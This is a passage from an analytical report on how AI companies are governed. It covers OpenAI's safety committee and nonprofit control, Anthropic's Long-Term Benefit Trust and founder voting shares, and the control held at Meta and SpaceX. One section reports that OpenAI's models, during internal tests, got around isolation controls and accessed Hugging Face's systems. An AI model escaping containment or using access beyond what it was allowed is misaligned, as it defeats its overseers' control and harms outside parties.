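Whether managers must wait for the committee's approval before a release depends partly on a contract that OpenAI has not published. The memorandum required the Foundation and OpenAI Group to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. The committee can also halt releases, but if that were its only power, managers could go ahead until it objected. The difference would matter when a launch was urgent and the committee's part-time members had not finished reading the test results. OpenAI agreed to give the contract to California's attorney general, but outsiders cannot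 check which rule applies to a particular release.

The memorandum has no procedure for managers who refuse to stop a release. Kolter could take the matter to OpenAI Group's board, which could order Altman to comply or dismiss him. If that board refused, the Foundation's board could replace its members. The Foundation could also sue to enforce the contract, but a lawsuit would take far longer than a launch. OpenAI can withdraw a model after launch if it runs on the company's own computers, but could not take back a model after letting people download its weights, the numbers that make it work.

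Managers are probably less likely to defy the committee openly than to disagree with it about what counts as a release. They might describe a new model as an update to an old one, or start with a small group of customers and call it a test. A committee that learned of such a launch from the news would have the formal authority to reverse it, but that decision would be harder once customers were using the product.

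### What the attorneys general can enforce

Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. It sets no fines, but disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, so Bonta could ask a judge to make OpenAI keep its promises. He also kept his general powers to supervise charities, and he agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information.

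Much of his practical influence comes from advance notice. The Foundation must tell him at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for OpenAI Group, a weakening of the Class N shares or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. He cannot veto it, but the notice gives him time to go to court before it takes effect. The Foundation must also notify him in advance of material changes to the committee's authority, although the memorandum sets no minimum period for this.

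Outside those decisions, Bonta's office can meet members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year and senior people from the business every quarter. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Delaware gets advance notice of significant governance changes, and its attorney general can act on behalf of the public, who are the Foundation's beneficiaries.

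Neither official has a right to approve a model, and the memorandum does not specifically require OpenAI to report when the committee halts or clears one. Some of the promises would also be much easier to enforce than others. A judge could tell whether OpenAI had shut Kolter out of a board meeting, but it would be far harder to prove that directors had thought about investors when they approved a release, because the minutes would almost certainly mention only the mission.

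### The nine directors on both boards

According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, the Foundation had 11 directors in the fall of 2026, a year after the restructuring. Nine of them, all but Kolter and Paul Christiano, also sat on OpenAI Group's board.

Critics think this overlap leaves the Foundation's control largely theoretical. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever made the business follow its values. He overstates the case, since the nonprofit's board had dismissed the chief executive two years earlier, but that board was much more separate from the business than today's, and the dismissal did not last.

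The more serious criticism is that the shared directors have to check their own decisions. As directors of OpenAI Group, they may approve a budget in the spring that relies on a major launch in the fall. If the tests go badly, the same people must decide, as directors of the Foundation, whether to support a delay that would wreck the budget. OpenAI needs revenue to pay for the additional $250 billion of Microsoft cloud services that, according to Fortune (2025), it agreed to buy when it restructured.

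Several directors also have business interests connected with OpenAI. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, who runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, were joining both boards. Not For Private Gain noted that both companies are significant enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Adam D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI, and that Taylor runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners. These ties don't prove that any director voted for the wrong reasons, but they do mean that some of the people who would have to enforce a halt could lose money or customers by doing so.

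The memorandum deals with divided loyalties mainly through annual training for the shared directors. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training, so an employee of the business helps teach directors when to put the mission ahead of the business.

There is still a reasonable case for sharing directors. A separate charity board would depend on executives to brief it, and they might tell it as little as possible if they expected it to interfere. Shared directors learn about the business while running it. They can also act quickly, because after hearing of a problem at an OpenAI Group meeting, they can meet as the Foundation's board the same afternoon. If the committee halts a release, they have the votes at OpenAI Group to make managers comply. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had formal powers over the brand but no such votes at its parent company,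 which did what it wanted without their agreement.

But most of these benefits don't require shared directors. Kolter and Christiano attend OpenAI Group's board meetings as observers, so they can hear what its directors hear without approving its budgets. The committee can also halt a release without waiting for the full board. The best remaining argument for shared directors is that they can enforce a halt, but only if enough of them want to.

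The table shows when the two Foundation-only directors' votes would change the outcome if managers refused to stop a release. OpenAI Group's board would vote on whether to make the managers comply, and the Foundation's board would vote on whether to replace the Group's directors. The table assumes that everyone attends, that a simple majority decides and that Kolter and Christiano both favor enforcement. The Foundation had ten directors before Christiano joined in September 2026.

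| Shared directors in favor, out of nine | OpenAI Group's board | Foundation's board with Kolter only | Foundation's board with Kolter and Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fails, 3–6 | Fails, 4–6 | Fails, 5–6 |
| 4 | Fails, 4–5 | Fails, 5–5 | Passes, 6–5 |
| 5 | Passes, 5–4 | Passes, 6–4 | Passes, 7–4 |

When Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on OpenAI Group's board, the Foundation's board could enforce a halt only if five shared directors agreed, and those five could already have enforced it at OpenAI Group. Christiano's arrival reduced the number to four, so the Foundation still needs several of the business's directors to agree, but it can now overrule a narrow majority of them.

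### Paul Christiano's appointment

OpenAI had promised California and Delaware that within a year of the restructuring, a second director would join Kolter in sitting only on the Foundation's board. Christiano was appointed on September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. The California memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), which could mean that one of the existing directors had to leave OpenAI Group's board. That would have reduced the number of directors on both boards, whereas adding Christiano left all nine in place. Delaware's version asks only for two directors who don't sit on OpenAI Group's board, and *OpenAI Report Card*, which is otherwise severe, accepts that Christiano satisfied the requirement.

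From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He helped develop the now standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. When the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment, it called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate and said it wanted people who would challenge prevailing assumptions.

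In his own statement, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He said these figures expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it "rises to the occasion", and he listed slowing development as one thing a company could do.

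The recusals that came with Christiano's appointment apply to his government job. He remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced models, but in that role he will stay out of anything related to OpenAI and out of all model evaluations. The Foundation announced no matching limits on what he can do as a director. He can therefore advise OpenAI on its models but can't help the government evaluate any company's models.

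*OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the appointment looked like public relations because it came soon after a serious security incident. That may be partly right, but Christiano has a vote either way. If OpenAI had only wanted to reassure people, it could also have chosen someone less likely to say publicly that the AI industry was not managing the risk. He may change decisions, or others may come to expect his dissent and discount it. Which happens will depend on votes that OpenAI does not publish.

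### What the committee has done

The main public evidence that the committee has used its power is Kolter's testimony that it formally requested a delay twice. He also said that nobody had pushed back. The public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. No public evidence shows that the committee has permanently blocked a model.

The absence of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays they could easily accept. Two polite requests are little evidence of what would happen if it tried to stop an expensive launch for six months.

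OpenAI withheld an important model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that OpenAI had "an extremely high bar" for models it gives to users. Neither her statement nor OpenAI's later account credited the committee. Its members may have objected privately, managers may have expected them to object, or managers may have reached the right decision on their own. The case shows that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a model even when the timing is embarrassing, but it can't be counted as a use of the committee's veto.

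The committee's part in the 2026 incident is also unclear. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in July, during internal tests, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them and accessed the systems of another company, Hugging Face. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on July 21, it promised a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee", and a spokesperson repeated the promise to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published its technical report on August 26.

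Overseeing a review afterward is different from overseeing the tests that went wrong. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that it did not know whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures, or whether the committee had acted on them. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents when Christiano joined, and OpenAI did not answer a question about his views, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*.

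The incident also showed a limit of the committee's best-known power, because the model mainly responsible was for internal use only and there was no release to stop. The committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their deployment, so it might have been able to intervene by requiring safety measures or using its approval right. How far those powers reach into training and testing depends on the contract and the board's 2024 resolution, neither of which has been published. If the greatest dangers arise before a model is ready for customers, authority over development may matter more than the power to stop a launch.

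To use that authority, the committee would need people who could follow the company's research from week to week. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the business, and the Foundation had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

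The Foundation could change this without asking the attorneys general for new powers. OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A few engineers who worked for the committee and had access to the company's test results would probably improve its oversight more than another part-time director. If the committee still lacks such engineers, it is because the Foundation's board, most of whose members also run the business, has chosen not to insist on them.

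### What a stock market listing would change

CBS News reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 for a stock market listing. A confidential filing lets regulators review a draft prospectus before the public sees it.

A listing would not in itself end the Foundation's control. New shareholders would dilute its stake, but it could still appoint directors as long as it kept its Class N shares. OpenAI would need the Foundation's approval to create most new kinds of shares that carried a vote on directors, and the Foundation would have to warn Bonta before agreeing to weaken its own rights. The greater danger is that investors might pressure the Foundation's board into weakening those rights. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contract would survive a listing.

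Investors could also react to a halt within minutes. If the share price fell by a tenth on the day the committee stopped a launch, an $852 billion company would lose about $85 billion in value. The directors would still have a legal duty to ignore that loss on a safety question, but many employees would be poorer, and the directors know that most employees threatened to quit in 2023 after the board fired Sam Altman.

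On the other hand, outsiders would learn more about the committee if OpenAI went public. American securities rules generally require companies to publish important contracts when they list, and these might include the one that defines the committee's approval right. OpenAI would probably also have to tell investors if the committee stopped a major product. Kolter revealed the two delays only because a lawyer asked him about them while he was testifying under oath.

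## Anthropic: a trust that chooses most of the directors

Anthropic's Class A shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, while OpenAI is still preparing to list. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the Trust cannot stop a release, and it cannot give orders to Anthropic's staff. It has to act through directors who are free to disagree with it, and the founders control most other shareholder votes.

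### What the Trust owns

In 2023, Anthropic traced the Trust to its first investment documents, from 2021, which provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". That committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime the company had lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan.

Anthropic meant the plan to fill a gap in company law. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but bystanders harmed by its products usually cannot. The directors of a public benefit corporation may consider bystanders, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue those directors. Anthropic thought that AI might do unusually great harm to bystanders, so it created what it called "a different kind of stockholder" to choose directors with the public in mind.

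*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains the trust's legal form, which the three helped design as Anthropic's outside lawyers. It is a "purpose trust", which Delaware allows to serve an aim instead of holding property for particular people, as most trusts do. Its aim matches Anthropic's own.

The Trust's power comes from a single share of Class T stock. The share has no claim on profits and no vote on general matters, but it lets the Trust elect and remove the Class T directors. In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic states that these directors will be a majority of the "authorized" members of the board. Nobody can therefore dilute the Trust's power simply by adding seats, because some of the new seats would have to be Class T seats. But authorized seats can be empty, so the Class T directors in office may not be a majority of the directors who can vote.

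Under the 2023 terms, the trustees also get advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. They can't veto these actions, but they have time to talk to the directors they chose. They can also ask for any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The written terms give these part-time overseers generous access, but they still have to know what to ask for.

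### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, became chair. The others were Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND; Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action; Zachary Robinson, who ran the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

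Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, as the boards of many hospitals do. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views before appointing anyone, but do not need their consent. Trustees serve one-year terms. Morley and colleagues present this as a way for trustees to reevaluate one another often, but it also lets the others easily drop an awkward trustee by not renewing the term.

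The Trust has been short of trustees for most of its existence. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in 2025, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar replaced Bahl and Robinson in January 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports that Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became the fourth trustee in July. Cuéllar left in August to work for Anthropic, which reduced the number to three.

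With so few trustees, each one matters a good deal. If they decide by majority, a decision takes three votes in a full group of five and two in a group of three.

### From one seat in five to four in seven

Anthropic promised in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, or earlier if the company reached certain milestones, some of them based on fundraising. The board then had five seats, of which the Trust was to elect one at first, then two, then three. Anthropic said it was phasing in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested structure and because it thought a young company worked better with fewer people to consult.

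A spokesperson quoted in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* said in December 2023 that the Trust elected one of the five directors at that point. The trustees chose Jay Kreps, then chief executive of the software company Confluent, in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later. By the spring of 2026, when Vas Narasimhan of Novartis joined, directors chosen by the Trust held four of the seven seats, giving them a majority, as Anthropic had promised, about a year before the deadline.

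That majority soon ended when Kreps stepped down on May 22, 2026, leaving three directors in Trust seats and three in the others. A tied vote fails, so while a Trust seat is empty, the other three directors can block anything the Trust's directors propose by voting together against it. The trustees can restore their majority by filling the seat, and a delay weakens only their own position.

The other members after Kreps left were Dario and Daniela Amodei, Chris Liddell, and Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Hastings is the lead independent director, according to the Reuters report *Who controls powerful AI?* in The Standard. At most companies, the lead independent director runs the sessions that managers don't attend. The job matters more than usual at Anthropic because the chair is also the company's president and the chief executive's sister.

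Narasimhan and Liddell are the only members of the safety and risk committee. Under Delaware's default rule, which Anthropic may have changed, both must agree before the committee can decide anything. Neither is an AI researcher, but Narasimhan runs a drug company, which cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has seen the trial results. That experience is closer to the committee's subject than most business careers are.

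### How the Trust could bring about a chief executive's removal

The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but the board can, and the Trust chooses most of the directors. The spokesperson told TheWrap that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President" even once it had chosen most of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* says the same, based on the 2026 prospectus.

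Suppose the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei. After agreeing among themselves, they would need to persuade all four Class T directors, who could then dismiss him by four votes to three, even if both Amodeis voted against it. If one of the four disagreed, the motion would fail by three votes to four, and the trustees would have to replace that director and try again. They could probably do so within a day, because the Trust holds the only Class T share and Delaware normally lets stockholders act by signing a written consent instead of holding a meeting.

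Amodei's absence from the vote would not affect his chances of keeping his job, because dismissing him would take four votes whether six or seven directors took part. But if all three directors outside Class T refused to attend, three of the four Class T directors would be enough to dismiss him.

Replacing directors is a slower way to get a result than it looks. New directors owe their duties to the company, its stockholders and its public benefit, and they may look into the complaint and decide that Amodei should stay. If the trustees made a candidate promise to vote against him, they would risk a lawsuit. New directors who dismissed the chief executive in their first week would also struggle to persuade the staff that they had decided carefully.

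In November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked Brian Israel, its general counsel, whether the company could suffer the same crisis as OpenAI. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that he told them it could not. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a repeat. Israel's answer was stronger when the Trust had one of five board seats. Now that it has four of seven, Hadfield's answer looks closer to the truth.

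Anthropic's structure makes a surprise dismissal of the chief executive less likely. Four people planned Altman's dismissal at OpenAI and told almost nobody, whereas Anthropic's trustees would have to involve at least some of the directors, any of whom might warn the chief executive. The directors would also need someone to run the company immediately, and most of the obvious candidates are Amodei's co-founders, who have votes of their own.

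### The founders' 50.1%

Investors bought 980 million shares in Anthropic's listing at $83 each, for $81.3 billion. About 956 million of the shares were new, and Anthropic was to receive roughly $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that the banks that underwrote the sale also had an option to buy up to 147 million more shares, which would bring the total to $93.5 billion. The Tech Portal adds that six technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, invested another $26 billion privately. The first public trade was at $111.50.

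A value of $1.1 trillion at $83 a share implies about 13 billion shares outstanding, so the public offering covered only about 7% of the company. The buyers have one vote per share. In the prospectus, as quoted in Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, Anthropic warned them that they could not change the outcome of a general vote "regardless of how they vote".

The Founder LLC holds a single Class F share that always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues. The LLC's seven members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the share, and four votes are normally enough to decide. Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder as well, is not a member.

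In an early version of the filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic justified the arrangement by saying that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warned that the arrangement could lead to decisions that hurt the value of the Class A shares.

Public shareholders would have almost no say in how Anthropic is run. A columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) wrote that they would have "zero voice", but Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which is based on the final prospectus, describes an exception. If no majority of the founders can agree, the Class F votes are generally cast in proportion to the Class A votes, so the other shareholders would decide.

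The founders, through Founder LLC, decide who fills the three seats outside Class T, but they can't use that vote to remove a Class T director. The founders and the Trust can each block the largest transactions. The Trust has no vote on a merger, but its directors can stop the board from approving one. If the board does approve a merger, the founders can still defeat it in the shareholder vote.

Founder control can also end. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* reports that the plan Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve in September 2026 would require three of the seven co-founders to keep a minimum number of shares. Under the final terms, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The Class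 A holders would then decide general votes, and the Trust would keep its seats.

At that point the board would divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to the Reuters report in The Standard. Companies once adopted such staggered boards mainly to fend off hostile takeovers, since a buyer could replace only a third of the directors each year. This structure would protect Anthropic in the same way after the founders had left. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

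### Who can override the Trust

The founders have one more power, which concerns the Trust itself. Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the Trust's powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change, as could the trustees and the directors until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could also impose a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this supermajority override a "failsafe" and said the required majority would rise as the Trust gained seats.

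The override survived the listing in some form. Libnanews notes that the Class T arrangement has its own conditions for amendment, and Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees' role probably depends on Class E, a class of stock for staff other than the co-founders. It carries no claim on profits and lets holders vote only on "certain limited matters", of which the future of the Trust seems the most likely.

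The help the founders would need depends on the threshold, and Anthropic gave no figure for it in 2023. The table shows three possible thresholds, assuming that the Class F share keeps its usual 50.1% in an override vote, leaving 49.9% for everyone else. To reach two-thirds, the founders would need another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of the remaining votes. The last column accounts for the founders' own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million for each founder, including some stock options. Together the founders hold about 1.7 billion, roughly 13% of all shares outstanding.

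| Threshold | Share of the remaining votes the founders need | Share they need from other people |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 33% | 20% |
| 75% | 50% | 37% |
| 85% | 70% | 57% |

The true figures are probably somewhat lower than those in the last column, because business partners hold many of their shares as Class N stock, which generally has no vote. Separate votes for Class E could raise or lower them.

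Under any of these thresholds, nobody could use the override without the founders, since everyone else together has only 49.9%. If the Class F share did not count, the founders would have only their own 13% or so, and outside investors could reach two-thirds or even 85% without them.

The lawyers presented the override in 2023 as a protection for stockholders against the trustees. If the Class F share counts in full, the override protects outside investors only when the founders agree with them. A fund manager angry about a delayed model can't act alone against the Trust, but the company's leaders and staff, whom the Trust's directors are supposed to oversee, can.

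This matters most if the Trust's directors ever dismiss Dario Amodei. OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023 and had to threaten to resign. At Anthropic, if the other founders and most of the staff took Amodei's side, they might be able to end the Trust's powers lawfully and then have the board bring him back. A listed company usually has to send its shareholders a formal proposal and wait some weeks for the vote, so the new leadership would have longer to win people over than OpenAI's directors had.

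### Does the Trust have real power?

The best-known criticism, a 2024 post titled *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, appeared well before the listing. It found two important gaps in the few public descriptions of the Trust. Anthropic had not published the supermajority thresholds, so outsiders could not tell how easily investors might cancel the arrangement. Morley and colleagues had written that the company and groups of long-standing stockholders could enforce the Trust, but had not said whether the trustees could.

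The second worry mostly goes away once "enforce" is explained. Usually the people a trust benefits can sue if the trustees neglect their duties. A purpose trust has no such people, so its founding documents have to name someone else who can sue. The trustees don't need a court's help to vote their own share. Still, if they ignored the public's interests, only Anthropic and its investors would have a stated right to take them to court.

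In 2024, it was reasonable to worry that big technology companies would capture Anthropic. Amazon and Google had recently invested billions of dollars in it, and nobody outside the company knew how large a majority could undo the Trust. Founder LLC has since made it harder for investors to do so, which should somewhat reassure people who had that worry, but not those who feared that Anthropic's own managers would escape oversight.

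Despite the claim that it is powerless, the Trust clearly has legal power, because the right to elect and remove a majority of directors is about as strong a right as company law offers. Parent companies control their subsidiaries through the same right. Trustees determined to change Anthropic's course could replace four directors and have a new policy within days, and the override could undo this only afterward.

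Whether the trustees would use this power remains doubtful, and Anthropic's management has several ways to influence who the trustees are. The company's board picked the first trustees, and the trustees must consult the chief executive about later ones. Asianet Newsable reports that "the company" planned to appoint a fifth trustee, though under the 2023 terms the trustees make that choice.

The listing rules also give management a way to influence who joins the board. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle board nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder elects most of the directors. According to the Reuters report in The Standard, Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the Trust's power over the board, and is using it to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. The Trust is meant to check the company's leaders, but its power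 allows one of them to help propose directors. The trustees can still choose other people for their own four seats.

Mowshowitz complains instead that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The appointments support this. Christiano was the only technical AI safety researcher among the first five trustees, and the three who joined later came from national security, law and economics. The directors the trustees chose ran large companies. These directors may be better than researchers at standing up to a chief executive, because they have held that job, but they are also more likely to need someone else to tell them when a safety argument is wrong.

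None of this proves that management controls the trustees. The trustees might choose experienced executives because they think a trillion-dollar company needs them, and Anthropic's leaders might agree for the same reason. Outsiders would see the same appointments whether management controlled the trustees or agreed with them. A contested appointment would show which was true, but there is no public record of one.

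Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, who drew the warning from Ben & Jerry's, worry about the opposite danger, that trustees will do too much. They see the override as a useful restraint, because trustees who might lose their powers have a reason not to provoke the stockholders. The restraint is weaker now that an override probably requires the founders' consent. Trustees would have little to fear from costing investors a fortune if the founders approved, but much more from confronting the founders over a dangerous model, even if the trustees were right.

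### Advice and the safety policy

The Trust spends most of its time on work other than electing directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions and that they would focus on long-range questions, such as whether its leaders had good reasons to test future models carefully. According to Libnanews, under the final prospectus the Trust appoints directors and gives advice, while the board sets strategy.

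The trustees also advise on the company's assessments of its own models. According to *The Filing*, published by thesythesis.ai, the Trust can request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports. A review such as METR's can give the trustees a second opinion that doesn't come from management. They could then question their directors about it, and the directors would know that the trustees could replace them.

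The 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the board to approve changes in consultation with the Trust, so the trustees could object to a change but not block it. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* That change bears directly on the Trust's purpose, but no public record shows whether the trustees supported it, opposed it or asked for something in return.

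The change drew plenty of criticism from elsewhere. Just before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement accusing Anthropic of abandoning its commitments. The signatories included Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize in economics for work on contracts.

There is no public evidence that the trustees have disagreed with Anthropic's management on this or any other subject, or that the Trust has ever removed a director. The trustees may have changed some decisions by objecting privately. Or they may have agreed with the company throughout, perhaps because they thought a pause by Anthropic alone would only let less careful rivals get ahead.

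Dario Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", he said. If he gave in to such pressure, the trustees would be better placed than any outside investor to respond, provided that they found out in time and had four directors willing to act.

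## Companies controlled by founders or a parent, and how the structures compare

Anthropic's founders control most shareholder votes, but a trust fills four of the seven board seats. At Meta and SpaceX, which have no such trust, each chief executive holds most of the votes, so he chooses the directors who are supposed to supervise him. Google DeepMind, the AI lab Google bought in 2014, has no independent board and answers to Google's management.

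### Directors against a controlling shareholder

The directors of a controlled company usually have the same legal powers as other directors, including the power to dismiss the chief executive. But if they dismiss the chief executive, the controlling shareholder can remove them, in some companies by written consent on the same day, and elect people who will reverse the decision.

Directors' one formal counterattack is to issue voting shares to other people until the controlling shareholder loses control. The directors of the broadcaster CBS tried this in 2018, after falling out with the Redstone family, which held about 80% of the votes. They voted, subject to court approval, for a dividend of new voting shares that would have cut the family's share of the votes to less than 20%. By then the family had rewritten the bylaws so that such a dividend needed the support of 90% of the directors,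 and a Delaware judge had refused to restrain the family in advance. The two sides settled that September, and CBS dropped the plan.

### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg has more than 61% of the votes at Meta, according to the shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*. He owns about 13% of the stock, but nearly all his shares carry ten votes each.

Holders of 92% of Meta's voting power took part in its annual meeting in May 2026 (Meta, 2026). Zuckerberg's 61% was therefore about 66% of the votes present, so a proposal he opposed could get at most about 34%. None of the ten shareholder proposals passed (Barchart, 2026). One would have phased out the ten-vote shares, and another would have made Meta publish voting results separately for each class of stock.

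Separate vote results would show how unhappy shareholders other than Zuckerberg are. Anti-Defamation League and JLens' *Proxy Memorandum* (2026) calculates that a proposal at the 2025 meeting won over 46% of the votes that weren't his. At 2026 attendance, the same support would appear as about 16% in the official total, making the discontent look marginal.

Meta's board has twelve members, and the company counts all of them except Zuckerberg as independent. The other directors could legally vote to dismiss him, but he could then replace them. They also cannot use his pay to influence him. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists his salary as $1 a year, with no bonus or new stock, though the company pays for his security.

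No committee of Meta's board is specifically responsible for AI safety. In 2025 the board set up a risk and strategy committee, which considers the main business risks and opportunities, and an audit and privacy committee, whose work includes how Meta uses data for AI. Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director, wrote to shareholders that the board had overseen Meta's AI strategy, its spending on talent and infrastructure, and the development of its most advanced models. He mentioned safety in the letter only in connection with young users.

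### SpaceX and the end of xAI's public benefit status

Elon Musk's control of SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, is harder to undo. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) projected that he would hold 82.3% of the votes after the listing if the banks took up their full option on extra shares, and SpaceX (2026) confirmed that they did. His Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, also let him alone elect 51% of the board, rounded up, or five of the eight directors. All voting shareholders elect the other three, and Musk has a majority of those votes too.

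The Class B shareholders keep the right to choose a majority of the directors as long as any Class B share exists. Musk owns nearly 92% of these shares, and most sales turn them into ordinary one-vote shares. He could therefore sell most of his stake and still choose that majority, as long as he kept more Class B shares than everyone else combined.

Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg and force him to overrule them in public. At SpaceX, only a majority of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chair or director, so the board cannot dismiss him.

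The directors have one limited way to try to dilute Musk's voting power. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they may issue preferred shares with voting rights without asking the shareholders, so in theory they could try what CBS's directors tried. But Nasdaq generally requires a shareholder vote before a company issues new shares worth 20% or more of the existing votes, and a smaller issue would leave Musk with about 69% of the votes. He also sits on the board, so he would probably hear of the plan, and he could remove the other directors by written consent before they voted on it.

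Boards often use stock awards to hold an executive to a target. In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted Musk a billion restricted Class B shares, which he will fully own only if the company reaches a series of market values and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. He can already vote the shares, so the award gives him ten billion votes whether or not the company meets those targets.

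SpaceX said in its prospectus that its board would have only two committees, one for audit and one for compensation and nominations, and that management would have the main responsibility for handling risks. It counted five of the eight directors as independent. One of them, Ira Ehrenpreis, also sits on the board of Musk's car company, Tesla. Another, Donald Harrison, is a senior executive at Google, which competes with xAI. Musk could remove from the board any member of the independent committee that the White House accord calls for.

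Other shareholders can do little about this. To put a proposal to a vote, they must hold at least $1 million of shares, or 3% of the total, for six months, and seek support from holders of 67% of the voting power. Shareholders other than Musk have less than 18% combined, so nobody can meet the second condition without asking Musk for support.

xAI once had a legal duty to the public. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation. As The Decoder explained at the time, Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of whether the company was having a positive effect on society, and a published report. xAI gave up this status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, during the same period in which Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose.

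xAI made the change so quietly that a year later Fortune (2025) still listed it as a public benefit corporation. The practical loss may have been small, since directors of such companies have wide discretion and Musk controlled xAI anyway. But an annual outside assessment would have given the public some information about a company that otherwise had little duty to provide any.

### Google DeepMind's attempt at independence

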